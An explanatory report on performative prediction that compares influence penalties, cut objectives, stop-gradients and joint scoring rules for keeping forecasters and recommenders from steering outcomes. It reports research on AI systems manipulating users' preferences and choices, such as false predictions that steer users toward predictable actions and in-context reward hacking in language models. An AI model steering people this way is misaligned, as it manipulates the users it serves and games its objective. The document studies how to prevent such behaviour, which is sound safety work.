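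The choice of baseline matters as soon as a forecaster publishes more than once. Suppose a model predicts each term whether a pupil will graduate. If the baseline is the pupil's chance at the start of the year, the model is penalized when the pupil improves for unrelated reasons, and it may gain from a forecast that holds the pupil back (interference). If the baseline is a year without forecasts (the inaction baseline), an early warning that brings the pupil extra help keeps adding to the penalty, and the model may gain from a later, overly optimistic forecast that leads the school to withdraw the help (offsetting). Comparing each forecast with withholding only that forecast (the stepwise baseline) avoids both problems. For a single forecast, the inaction and stepwise baselines are the same.

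A measure of this kind already exists for firms. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as

P = sup over f of (1/|U|) · Σᵤ E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]

U is the set of people who use the firm's service, z(u) is the current data about person u, and z_f(u) is what that data would be if the firm deployed predictor f. The average after "sup" is the change that one predictor causes, which an influence penalty would penalize. The "sup" takes the largest change the firm could cause, so performative power measures how much the firm could change the data, whether or not it does.

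Hardt and colleagues show that a firm with little performative power has little to gain from steering people. They compare a firm that fits its predictor to existing data with one that also takes the predictor's effects into account. The first firm's loss exceeds the second's by at most 4LP, where P is the firm's performative power and L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data.

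The bound is informative only when the performative power P is small. Suppose the status quo is a film with no published forecast, and a forecast of 0 can turn hits into flops but never the reverse. The film forecaster's performative power is then 0.48, and the bound allows a gain of up to 1.92, even though a Brier loss cannot exceed 1. The actual gain was 0.16. If P were 0.01, the bound would limit the gain to 0.04.

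Power also depends on the market. In a simplified model, Hardt and colleagues find that a monopoly has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each user, and that two firms competing with identical services can have none. A forecast would presumably have less influence if readers could easily check it against several others than if it were the only one available.

### A recommender that pays for changing its users

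The closest existing system is a recommender. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) addressed a recommender's incentive to change users' tastes in order to raise long-term engagement.

The researchers tested their remedy on simulated users, because nobody can observe real people's preferences directly. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and most users started near the same point. The researchers deliberately made users choose less randomly in two regions of the circle, so that a recommender could raise engagement by moving users' tastes there.

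They used two baselines. One was the user's initial tastes. The other was the tastes the user would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random, which they call "natural" preference shifts and treat as an approximation to having no recommender. To measure deviation, they took the items that users chose under the recommender and calculated how engaging those items would have been to the same users with the baseline tastes. The training objective was

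E[ engagement with actual tastes + ν₁ · engagement with initial tastes + ν₂ · engagement with natural tastes ]

with equal weight on all three terms. This is an influence penalty in another form. Each distance is engagement with actual tastes minus engagement with baseline tastes, so the objective equals, apart from its overall scale, ordinary engagement minus one-third of each distance.

The table gives the results for recommenders trained and evaluated on the true simulated users. "Short-sighted" recommenders optimize only the user's next choice, and "long-term" ones optimize the whole interaction.

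| Recommender | Engagement with actual tastes | With initial tastes | With natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement, but from items that the same users would on balance have disliked if their tastes had developed naturally. The penalty largely reversed this. It also reduced engagement, measured by users' actual tastes, by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. The higher numbers in the last two columns show that training achieved its aim. Whether these users are better off depends on how good the baselines are, and the authors warn that a system should not simply try to keep people's preferences from changing.

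In practice, a designer would have to estimate how users change. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to do this on 7,500 simulated histories that recorded only what users saw and what they chose. A penalized recommender trained inside this learned model did almost as well as one trained on the true users, scoring a total of 15.52 across the three measures compared with 16.05. The learned model was worse at estimating the size of the influence. For the unpenalized long-term recommender, it estimated engagement with natural tastes at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked the recommenders correctly, which is enough to choose between two systems but not to set a precise penalty.

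### Penalties and limits since 2025

Much of this work has been done in simple environments. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures such as relative reachability are hard to apply to advanced agents, because the measures require observing the full state of the environment, which nobody can do in the settings where such agents work.

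One way around this is to penalize a narrower effect. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) did so with language-model agents that do each other favors while working on code. Some favors were traps that could harm an absent team. Penalizing harmful favors reduced the share of trap favors that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of favors instead of 77.5%. This is evidence that a side-effect penalty can work on current kinds of agents, but the researchers had to specify the harm in advance, which general impact measures try to avoid.

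Other proposals limit influence instead of penalizing it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, call it implausible to prevent AI systems from influencing people's preferences and want to govern that influence instead. In their scheme, a system may pursue its estimate of a person's well-being only through policies that meet certain constraints, including limits on how far it may shift the person's preferences or beliefs. A large enough gain in accuracy can justify any amount of influence under a weighted penalty, but not under a fixed limit. They sketch the proposal mathematically and report no experiment.

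Users could also set the limit themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a person who chooses how far their opinion may drift and clicks on recommendations less often to stay within that limit. In the model, someone who always clicks ends up with opinions biased toward the recommendations, while someone who gradually stops using the system drifts back to their original view. This method doesn't need the platform's cooperation, but it requires users to notice that their opinions are changing.

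### Effects that do not help the score

Supporters of a penalty also want to catch side effects, which the concept of an instrumental control incentive leaves out. A broader concept, the impact incentive, covers them. Let W be a variable, π′ a baseline policy such as publishing nothing, δ a measure of distance and c a positive threshold. There is an impact incentive on W if every optimal policy π satisfies

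E[ δ( W_π, W_π′ ) ] > c

where W_π is the value W takes when the system follows π. In the company example, the only optimal forecast under the cut objective is 6, and publishing it raises the profit by 1.8. The forecaster therefore has an impact incentive on the profit for any threshold below 1.8, although it has no instrumental control incentive.

The corresponding test on a causal diagram is easier to meet. A diagram with one decision admits an impact incentive on W if and only if chains of arrows lead from the decision to both W and a utility node. The chain to the utility node does not have to pass through W. A published forecast affects its readers, and the scoring rule uses the forecast directly, so both chains remain even after a designer cuts the path from the outcome to the score.

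An influence penalty limits the size of the impact incentive. Among policies that do equally well on the ordinary objective, the one with the smallest measured impact scores best under the penalty. Like the requirement to keep a user's political views constant, the penalty also creates an instrumental control incentive, here to keep the outcome near its baseline. Designers sometimes want this incentive. If they worry that extremist content creators are radicalizing users, they may want a recommender that actively counteracts the radicalization, which an objective that merely leaves out users' opinions would not produce.

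*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to show that ignoring one's influence can, but does not always, make it larger. The paper measures a forecaster's impact by the "mean shift", the difference between the event's average after the forecast and what it would have been if forecasts had no effect. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, the response strength in the paper's equations is 0.3, and people's reactions push the event toward the forecast. A forecaster that exploits its influence publishes 67.5% and raises the chance to about 62%, while one that ignores its influence publishes 60% and changes nothing.

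The ranking reverses if reactions push the event away from the forecast, as when drivers avoid a road with predicted congestion. The forecaster that ignores its influence again publishes 60%, and the chance falls to 54%. The one that accounts for its influence publishes about 54%, and the chance falls only to about 56%. The cut objective would also lead to a forecast of 60%, so it would allow the larger shift. A penalty would count that shift, but too heavy a penalty would be worse, because it would push the forecast toward 40%, the only forecast that causes no shift here.

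Supporters also value a penalty because it still allows small, useful effects. Khosrowi, as reported by Fybish and Susnjak, distinguishes between welcoming the influence of predictions and trying to counteract it. He finds both unsatisfactory, because the first can let values shape models in ways that damage their credibility and the second can give up real benefits. A moderate penalty is a compromise between the two. A forecast that slightly improves a pupil's chance of graduating incurs little penalty, while one that transforms the outcome has to be much more accurate to be worth publishing. However, the measure does not distinguish between helping the pupil and harming them.

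Finally, a forecaster's operator can keep measuring influence after deployment by withholding a random share of forecasts and comparing how often the predicted event happens with and without publication. If the penalty uses a distance between distributions, these frequencies are enough to estimate it, and there is no need to work out what would have happened in any individual case.

Outsiders may be able to do something similar. Hardt and colleagues point out that an investigator can estimate performative power without knowing a firm's objective or how the firm optimizes it. For a platform that ranks content, they derive a lower bound on this power from existing studies of how much more often people choose an item in the first position than in the second. The bound assumes that what one viewer sees does not affect what others do. An auditor could use this kind of evidence to show that a system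 is changing people's behavior, even if its developers never intended it to.

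## Does each approach remove the incentive or only shrink it?

A penalty reduces the forecaster's incentive to use its influence, while the cut objective removes that incentive. We can see how much this matters in the film example by working out the best forecast under each.

Let x = p − 0.6 be the distance between the published forecast and the honest one. After publication, the film has a 0.6 + 0.8x chance of being a hit, and the ordinary expected loss is

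0.24 − 0.16x − 0.6x²

This is lowest at x = 0.4, the forecast of 1. Under the cut objective, the expected loss is instead

0.24 + x²

The best forecast is now 0.6, and any other forecast scores worse. The incentive to steer is gone because the formula no longer includes the response strength of 0.8. The best forecast would still be 0.6 if cinemas reacted half as strongly.

### Why a squared penalty leaves some steering

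Now suppose the designer keeps the ordinary loss and penalizes the square of the film's shift, λ(0.8x)². The total is

0.24 − 0.16x + (0.64λ − 0.6)x²

Until λ passes 1.25, the best forecast is still 1. The forecaster simply accepts the penalty. Beyond that point the best forecast is

p = 0.6 + 0.08 / (0.64λ − 0.6)

| Penalty weight λ | Best forecast | Chance of a hit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.25 | 1 | 0.92 |
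| 2 | 0.718 | 0.694 |
| 5 | 0.631 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.614 | 0.611 |
| 100 | 0.601 | 0.601 |

The best forecast gets closer to 0.6 as the weight grows but never reaches it. A squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so a small step away from the honest forecast adds almost no penalty, while the gain from that step is proportional to its size. At λ = 10, moving from 0.6 to 0.61 lowers the ordinary loss by 0.00166 and adds a penalty of 0.00064. For large weights, the best forecast still shifts the film's chances by about 0.1/λ, so halving the shift requires doubling the weight.

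This is a familiar property of squared penalties. As *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) explains, a squared penalty for breaking a constraint generally gives the constrained solution only in the limit as the penalty's weight goes to infinity. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is also flat at zero shift. For small shifts in the film's chances, it is roughly the squared shift divided by 0.48.

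An event whose unshown chance is exactly one-half is an exception. Uncertainty peaks there, so a tiny push in either direction gains almost nothing, and a large enough squared penalty makes the honest forecast the best one. For other events, the forecaster still has an incentive to push toward whichever result was already more likely. A shift from 0.6 to 0.611 hardly matters for one film, but a forecaster covering thousands of events would have a reason to nudge nearly all of them toward certainty.

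### A penalty that can make honesty optimal

The result changes if the designer penalizes the absolute size of the shift, λ · 0.8|x|. This penalty has a sharp corner at zero, so it penalizes even the smallest shift in proportion to its size. The best forecast stays at 1 while λ is below 0.5 and then jumps to exactly 0.6.

The threshold is the largest reduction in ordinary loss that a forecast can achieve per unit of influence. Forecasting a hit with certainty lowers the ordinary loss by 0.16 and shifts the film's chances by 0.32, a reduction of 0.5 per unit. No other forecast achieves more, so steering doesn't lower the total loss when the penalty is above 0.5 per unit of influence.

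Optimization researchers call this an exact penalty, because a finite weight is enough to enforce the constraint exactly. *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) gives the usual rule that the weight must exceed the largest Lagrange multiplier. A constraint's Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which the objective would improve if we loosened that constraint slightly. Here the constraint is zero influence, and the multiplier is 0.16/0.8 = 0.2.

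That is lower than 0.5 because the rule compares the honest forecast only with forecasts close to it. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) uses the term "least exact penalty parameter" for the smallest weight that makes a constrained solution a local minimum, meaning it does better than its immediate neighbors. For the film, this weight is 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.5, a forecast of 0.6 does better than 0.59 or 0.61, but a forecast of 1 does better still.

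Training can go wrong even when λ is above 0.5. At λ = 0.6, the honest forecast has the lowest loss, 0.24, compared with 0.272 for a forecast of 1. But if training starts from a forecast above about 0.87 and reduces the loss in small steps, the forecast moves up to 1 and stays there. Every small step toward the honest forecast of 0.6 improves the score only when λ is above 0.8.

Some evidence suggests that the shape of a penalty matters for neural networks too. *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) reports tests in which a network had to classify images of handwritten digits while meeting constraints on how well it reconstructed them. For all but one setting of the squared penalty, there was a linear penalty with which the network satisfied more constraints and classified more accurately. In the remaining case, the network trained with the squared penalty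 largely ignored the constraints. The constraints did not concern influence, so the tests show only that linear penalties can work better in training.

### What exactness requires

The designer has to know how much a forecaster could gain per unit of influence. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) notes that in optimization generally, the threshold weight is unknown in practice, so the usual procedure is to solve the problem repeatedly with increasing weights.

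For a yes-or-no question under the Brier loss, we can do better. If a forecast moves the event's chance from q₀ to q, the uncertainty term falls by

(q − q₀)(q + q₀ − 1)

The second factor is at most 1 in size, so the gain per unit of influence is also at most 1. Any weight above 1 is therefore enough, however people respond to forecasts, as long as publishing q₀ leaves the chance at q₀. The film meets this condition, but the congested road described earlier does not.

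The logarithmic score has no such universal weight. A forecaster who can make a 99% likely event certain gains about 5.6 per unit of influence. For a 99.99% likely event the gain is about 10.2, and it keeps growing as the starting probability approaches 100%. A designer would therefore have to set the weight according to how close to certain the events might be.

The measure of influence must also be right. Suppose λ = 1 and the designer mistakenly believes that the film's unshown chance is 0.65. The best forecast is then 0.6625, because publishing it raises the chance of a hit to 0.65 and brings the penalty to zero. The forecaster now has an incentive to move the film's chance to the designer's mistaken estimate.

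A subtler problem is that random errors may, in practice, keep even an absolute-value penalty from fully removing the steering. Suppose the baseline is correct but each estimate of the shift contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging over many noisy estimates rounds off the corner of the penalty, and with λ = 1 the best forecast becomes about 0.618. *Parallel Optimization* describes a similar effect when mathematicians deliberately smooth an exact penalty to make it easier to optimize, and the solution then satisfies the constraints only approximately.

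The penalty is zero when a forecast has no influence, so it does no harm in that case. Oesterheld and colleagues point out, however, that ordinary regularization, which adds a term to the loss to keep a model's outputs stable, would make the scoring rule improper. Honest reports would then no longer be optimal, even for events that the forecast cannot affect.

### A reason to hold the film at its baseline

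With an accurate absolute-value penalty and λ = 1, the best forecast is 0.6 and the expected loss is 0.24, the same as under the cut objective, but the two forecasters still have different incentives.

The penalty keeps the path from the forecast through the film's success to the score and adds another arrow from the film's success to the score. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, points out that an impact measure therefore gives a system a control incentive on the variable the measure is meant to protect.

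We can check this with the earlier test for an instrumental control incentive. We keep the forecast at 0.6 but give the film the 0.92 chance of success it would have after a forecast of 1. Under the penalized objective, the Brier loss falls to 0.176, but the penalty adds 0.32, for a total of 0.496. The film's success affects this score, so the incentive exists. Under the cut objective, the same change leaves the loss unchanged at 0.24.

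With an accurate baseline this incentive is harmless, because the honest forecast already leaves the film's chance at the baseline. It becomes harmful when something other than the forecast changes the film's chance after the baseline is estimated. Suppose the designer estimates a baseline of 0.6, and then an award nomination raises the film's unshown chance to 0.7 and changes the response function to 0.14 + 0.8p. The honest forecast is now 0.7, and publishing it would not change the film's chance. But the penalty still measures distance from 0.6, so the best-scoring forecast is 0.575, which lowers the film's chance to 0.6 and cancels the benefit of the nomination. This is the interference problem from the sushi example.

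An outdated baseline would also mislead a forecaster under the cut objective. If the designer scored the forecaster on the old estimate, it would publish 0.6, and the film's chance would fall to 0.62. But the forecaster would gain nothing from that fall, so it would have no incentive to make the fall larger. With withheld episodes, the forecaster can avoid this error, because nominations also affect the outcomes in those episodes and it can learn from those outcomes.

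### What training does without the performative gradient

So far we have compared the forecasts that score best. Most machine learning reaches a forecast gradually, by following a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change in the model would lower the loss most quickly. For the film, the gradient of the ordinary loss has two parts:

2(p − f(p)) + 0.8(1 − 2p)

The first part of the gradient treats the outcome as given and moves the forecast toward it. The second part, the performative gradient, accounts for the forecast's effect on the outcome. At the honest forecast of 0.6, the first part is zero and the second is −0.16, so the entire incentive to exaggerate comes from the performative gradient. Programmers can remove it with a stop-gradient. Ordinary supervised learning already leaves it out because it treats each recorded outcome as a fixed label.

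Removing the performative gradient is not the same as using the cut objective. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, show that training without the performative gradient leads to fixed points under suitable conditions. The film's fixed point equals its chance when no forecast is shown, so both methods give 0.6. The methods give different answers for the company described earlier. It would make 6 with no forecast, and with a published forecast it makes 70% of that plus 60% of the forecast. Training on published forecasts without the performative gradient leads to 10.5, which is accurate once people have read it, while the cut objective leads to 6.

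The incentive can also return when outputs or training methods are selected by their scores. Reinforcement learning often tries various outputs and makes the ones that scored well more likely. If a forecaster tries 0.55 and 0.65 for the film, 0.65 scores better, and the method reinforces it whether the improvement came from accuracy or influence. Treutlein and Hudson describe another case, in which developers compare several training methods and keep the one with the lowest total loss. This favors methods that produce steering, even if each one uses a stop-gradient.

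### Training steering in and out

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) tested whether training could prevent steering and whether it could remove steering that a model had already learned. In these experiments, a simulated user reads a model's predictions of what each of eight actions would lead to, then chooses one. Eight variables describe the situation, and there are eight possible outcomes, whose true probabilities are determined by a randomly generated neural network. The user's preferences are also randomly generated, and the user tends to choose the actions that look best.

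The predictor can influence which action the user takes, even though it cannot change what that action leads to. In a simpler case from Hudson, one action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has a 25% chance. If the predictor reports this honestly, the user chooses the first action, and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is about −0.69. If it falsely gives the first action a 20% chance, the user chooses the second, which is more predictable, and the expected score improves to about −0.56. The false prediction goes undetected because the user never tries the first action. More generally, Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can fail to reward the correct forecast, even if the forecast is conditional on information that removes its effect on the quantity it predicts.

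Hudson proposes a joint scoring rule that gives each predictor its own score minus the average score of its rivals. If a false prediction leads the user to an action with a more predictable outcome, the rivals' scores rise just as much, so the predictor gains no advantage. Hudson proves that with at least two predictors and a suitable rule for choosing actions, the user takes the action they would most prefer. The proof assumes that all the predictors have access to the true probabilities.

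The first experiment included the performative gradient so that a model could learn to steer the user's choices. Hudson compared ordinary training with two versions of the joint rule. In one, the model competed against an identical copy of itself. In the other, randomly switching off parts of the network produced two slightly different predictions, which competed with each other.

The ordinary model became the most accurate about the actions the user took, because it steered the user toward predictable ones. An evaluation that checked only those actions would have ranked it first. But its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's results stopped improving early. With either version of the joint rule, accuracy across all eight actions rose and the user's results kept improving.

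The second experiment started with a model that had already learned to steer and retrained it in three ways. Two used the joint rule again, one with competition between identical copies and the other with competition between slightly different predictions. The third removed the gradient that ran through the user's choice. Removing the gradient reduced steering about as well as competition between identical copies, which Hudson expected because the two methods produce nearly the same gradients. Competition between slightly different predictions reduced steering faster and further, and left the model more accurate and the user better off. Its difference from removing the gradient was statistically significant.

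Removing the reward for steering did not remove all the steering the model had learned. One likely reason is that when a model talks users out of an action, it gets few examples of what the action leads to, so training rarely corrects its predictions about that action. Hudson suggests that slightly different predictions help because the more accurate one gains when the user takes the misrepresented action.

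The results held when Hudson used the Brier score, more than two competitors, or a model first trained on historical data. But the experiments used a small artificial setting, and they did not test the cut objective, because the models' scores still depended on what the user did after reading the predictions. In *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a post about the project, Hudson gives more weight to the proofs and doubts that experiments on current models reveal much about more goal-directed systems.

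### What the objective rewards and what the system learns

All these results concern the training objective. Treutlein and Hudson warn, as Dai did about counterfactual oracles, that a model may optimize a different goal in new situations even if training rewards the right behavior on every example.

Whether a system has an incentive to influence its surroundings depends on what we count as the agent. Carey gives the example of a program that uses Q-learning, which estimates the reward each action will eventually bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole program is the agent, it may have an incentive to control its future surroundings, because they affect its reward, but if the agent is only the part that picks the action, its influence on those surroundings is a side effect. The program is the same in both cases, so any harmful influence could be just as finely tuned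 to its goal.

The gap between objective and system matters especially for the cut objective. Suppose one film forecaster predicts what will happen if nobody reads its forecast, and another tries to make its forecast match the outcome by any available means. In withheld episodes, nobody reads the forecasts, so the second forecaster cannot steer the outcome. Both get exactly the same score, and training on those episodes does not favor either one. Once cinemas can read the forecasts, the first forecaster publishes 0.6 and the second publishes 1. In the post, Hudson raises the same worry about any training limited to cases where predictions have no effect.

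An influence penalty has an advantage here, because training can include cases where the forecaster is able to steer and loses points for doing so. Hudson suggests something similar for large models, whose early training would include examples where a prediction could influence a simple AI decision-maker. The model might learn to avoid steering only in examples of that kind, though Hudson considers this somewhat unlikely.

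## Influence that remains when nothing rewards it

Even if training succeeds completely and the forecaster has no incentive to influence its readers, they still read the forecast, and in the company example their reaction still raises the profit from 6 to 7.8. The main objection to cutting is that a predictor with no incentive to influence an outcome may influence it anyway. How much that matters depends on whether unplanned influence tends to do harm.

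### The stability assumption

With their stability condition, Farquhar and colleagues assume that influence is unlikely to do harm when nothing rewards it. They relate this to the difference between safety and security in computing. A website that makes users type "Delete my repo" before it erases their code protects them from accidents, but not from an intruder who wants to delete the code. A secret password would protect against both. The cut objective suits things that, like the site without a password, are hard to damage by accident but easy to damage on purpose.

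Showing that something is stable is much harder than showing that it is unstable, which takes only one harmful accident. If someone could deliberately manipulate a user's opinions, then some sequence of posts does harm, and a recommender that isn't rewarded for changing those opinions might still show that sequence for another reason. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who would be radicalized by the posts they find most interesting. They conclude that stability is a matter of degree and that only evidence about the particular case can support a claim of stability.

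Language models can cause similar by-products. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) show that when a model's outputs change the world and the world then affects its later outputs, the model can cause harmful side effects as it pursues its objective.

Forecasts can be unstable too. In the bank example described earlier, publishing a forecast between the fixed points of 0.6 and 0.9 makes the chance of a run higher than the forecast. Suppose the chance would be 0.7 if nobody published anything. The cut objective then rewards a forecast of 0.7, and worried readers push the chance above that, even though the forecaster gains nothing from a run.

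### Predictors that change their own data

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built for *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes the data it later receives. A news recommender can cause such a shift by changing what its users like or by driving some of them away, and either change may make clicks easier to predict. The shift can also be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes crashes rarer.

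Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the training method does not lead the system to act on it. In one of their tests, a predictor repeatedly guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the predictor's guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number is exactly zero in the next round, which makes it easy to predict.

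Predictors trained in the ordinary way, by small steps that reduce their current error, almost never accepted a worse score in one round to make the next one easier. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many predictors side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, predictors often made this trade. The loss function was the same, but selecting predictors by score had revealed the incentive to make later rounds easier.

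The proposed remedy, context swapping, gives every predictor its own copy of the environment and moves the predictors between copies at each step. If a predictor makes its copy easier to predict, the next predictor placed there benefits, so the first gains no advantage over the others.

Context swapping worked well in the guessing test and in a second test, where an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The agent was supposed to maximize only its reward in the current round, which is always higher if it defects, but cooperating raises its reward in the next round. Context swapping brought cooperation close to its level under ordinary training, although the agent still cooperated up to 20% of the time in a population of ten with selection after every step.

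In the simulated recommender, population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce either change.

### Drift without an incentive

The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, a recommender shows articles to a sample of users. Users who like the articles they see visit more often, and users become slightly more interested in whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues ran 20 copies of this environment for 2,000 steps, selecting among the recommenders every 10 steps, and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

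One application of the path-specific objective treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust. On this view, a recommender may try to earn return visits through good service but should not try to change people's tastes. The objective was applied when selecting among recommenders, by recalculating each one's score with replacement values for its users' interests. A recommender could then no longer win by having made its users more predictable.

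The table compares the three ways of choosing replacement values with the alternatives.

| Method | Interests used for selection | Drift in users' interests |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Users' actual interests | The standard for comparison |
| Fixed state | Interests at the start | Less than with no intervention |
| State baseline | Starting interests, with each user's favorite topic gaining slightly at every step | Less than with no intervention |
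| Policy baseline | Interests after simulated random recommendations | Less than with no intervention, and slightly less than with the other two baselines |
| Context swapping | Actual interests, with recommenders changing environments at every step | Slower at first, greater later |
| Random recommendations | None, because nothing learns | Some drift |

The path-specific objective reduced drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy and, as intended, did not affect changes in loyalty. But some drift remained. Users grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations change their tastes. Accurate recommendations change those tastes faster because they keep repeating the same topics.

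Krueger and colleagues built this reaction into the simulation, so the experiment cannot show how much real users would drift. It does show that the incentive caused some of the simulated drift, because removing the incentive reduced it. The rest came from ordinary good recommendations.

Farquhar and colleagues also explain why context swapping only weakens the incentive. The rotation eventually brings a recommender back to an environment it has already changed, where it can still benefit from the change. The environments also become less alike over time. The path-specific objective is based on what would have happened from the current starting point, whereas context swapping moves the recommender to users with a different history.

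At first, the constant changes kept drift low by slowing learning. Later, the variety made the recommenders more accurate, which increased drift.

### How the manipulative choice can return

In the simulation, the remaining influence was a by-product of good recommendations. Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* that removing the reward for influence can also fail in a worse way, because the system can make the same manipulative choice as before. They criticize the proposal to reward a recommender for the clicks it would get if users still had their original opinions.

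A patented technique from mobile games illustrates the problem. The game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive item. The player loses, decides that the item made the difference, and buys it. The designers could remove the incentive to change the player's opinion of the items by having the system choose opponents according to what the player would buy with their original opinion.

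In the case where this works, the player can buy a longsword or a flashy sword that costs more but is no better. Losing to either weapon teaches the player that swords are useful in the game, but losing to the flashy sword also makes the player overrate it. Once the system bases its prediction on the player's original opinion of the sword, it predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword whichever opponent it picks, so it gains nothing by picking the one with the flashy sword.

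If an equally flashy mace replaces the flashy sword, losing to one also starts to teach players how to fight with it, because they use a mace differently. Skill and opinion then change together. To apply the cut, the system must predict what someone with the new mace skills and the old opinion would buy. It has never observed such a player, so two explanations fit its data equally well.

| Learned explanation of purchases | Predicted purchase after losing to the mace, with the original opinion restored | Best-scoring opponent |
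|---|---|---|
| Players buy the weapon they rate highest | Longsword | Either |
| Players buy the weapon they know how to use | Mace | The one with the mace |

If the system has learned the explanation based on skill, it uses skill in place of opinion and promotes the mace exactly as it did before the cut.

Armstrong and Gorman expect trouble of this kind whenever the cut variable and the remaining ones have "mutual information", meaning that knowing one helps predict the other. More data may not solve it, because players who learn to use the mace without coming to overrate it will be rare and perhaps odd. One might be an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks, and the system could end up treating everyone according to that artist's behavior. Carey and colleagues had similarly warned, when they proposed the recommender design, that the absence of an incentive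 means little in practice if one variable can serve as a proxy for another.

The film forecaster could have the same problem if its designer cuts only some of the reactions to a forecast. Suppose a high forecast brings both more screens and more press coverage, always in the same proportion, but only the screens affect the film's success. The designer cuts the path through the screens and relies on a model fitted to past films. The data from those films can't separate the effects of screens and coverage, so the model may attribute any share of the combined effect to coverage. The best forecast is 0.6 if the model attributes none of the effect to coverage, 0.8 if it attributes half, and 1 if it attributes all of it, the same as if the designer had cut nothing.

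Withheld episodes avoid this problem because the score depends on an actual outcome and nobody has to predict an unfamiliar combination. Armstrong and Gorman make a related point about Armstrong's earlier method, which involves imagining a different result for a future random event. The system's decisions are unconnected to that event, so they share no information with it.

### Side effects and indifference

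Tom Everitt, who helped design the recommender proposal, agreed in a comment on the post that a variable without a control incentive is not necessarily safe from the system's influence. He and his co-authors had therefore renamed the concept the "instrumental" control incentive, to distinguish it from control as a side effect. The post's authors replied that the danger goes further, because with mutual information a system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. Everitt accepted that there might be subtleties here.

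The mace example does not refute the path criterion. The theorem Everitt and colleagues prove concerns a known causal diagram, but the system in the example has to learn from data what causes a purchase. If it learns the wrong cause, the theorem is still true but offers little protection.

Even a correct model would not always prevent the outcome. If skill with a mace really does lead players to buy maces, the opponent with the mace is also the better choice under the cut objective. The player's inflated opinion of the mace is then a genuine side effect.

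Koen Holtman, who wrote *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, emphasizes in other comments that cutting makes the system indifferent to changes in opinion, so it will not give up anything to cause them.

In Holtman's example, a site suggests five posts one at a time, and the user leaves after declining one. The user has a 50% chance of opening a cat post and a 40% chance of opening a panda post, but reading one panda post changes the user's opinion, so they open all the others. Five panda posts therefore get an average of 2 clicks, compared with about 0.97 for five cat posts. A recommender that ignores the change of opinion predicts only about 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so it shows the cat posts.

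The recommender can still influence the user's opinions. If every available post would change the user's mind about something, the recommender will change it whatever its objective is. For this reason, Holtman prefers to say that cutting "suppresses" an incentive, not that it removes one.

For the game, Holtman suggests also cutting the path through the player's skill. Each further cut makes the system less able to increase sales, and after enough cuts designers could more easily choose opponents at random. But a forecaster can still be useful after its designer cuts every path through its readers, because it can still be right or wrong about what would happen if nobody read its forecasts.

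### What a penalty would catch

Because an influence penalty also counts side effects, it can break a tie between two equally accurate choices. In the sword example, the cut leaves the system indifferent between the two opponents, so it may still choose the flashy sword by chance. If the designer can measure the player's opinion, any penalty on changing it, however small, will favor the longsword.

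A forecaster that publishes only a number rarely faces such a tie, because a strictly proper scoring rule gives one number the best expected score. Ties appear when the forecaster also chooses the words that accompany the number. For example, it could publish the film's 60% chance with a dull explanation or a thrilling one. The cut objective scores both the same, since nobody reads either in a withheld episode. A penalty on influence would favor the explanation that changes the film's chances less.

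When accuracy and low influence conflict, the result depends on the penalty weight. Suppose the company's forecaster minimizes its squared error on the published outcome plus λ times the absolute change in profit.

| Objective | Best forecast | Profit after publication | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 8.625 | 9.375 | 3.375 |
| Penalty, λ = 2.4 | 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
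| Penalty, λ = 4 or more | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Cut objective | 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |

When the penalty's weight is below 2.4, the penalized forecaster changes the profit more than a forecaster with the cut objective does. The ordinary loss favors the fixed point of 10.5, and a weak penalty pulls the forecast only partway down. At a weight of 4 or more, the influence disappears, but only because the forecaster publishes 3, which is half of what the company then earns.

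A penalty also applies to changes that people would welcome, such as changing their minds after hearing a good argument. Krueger and colleagues do not want a system to prevent such changes.

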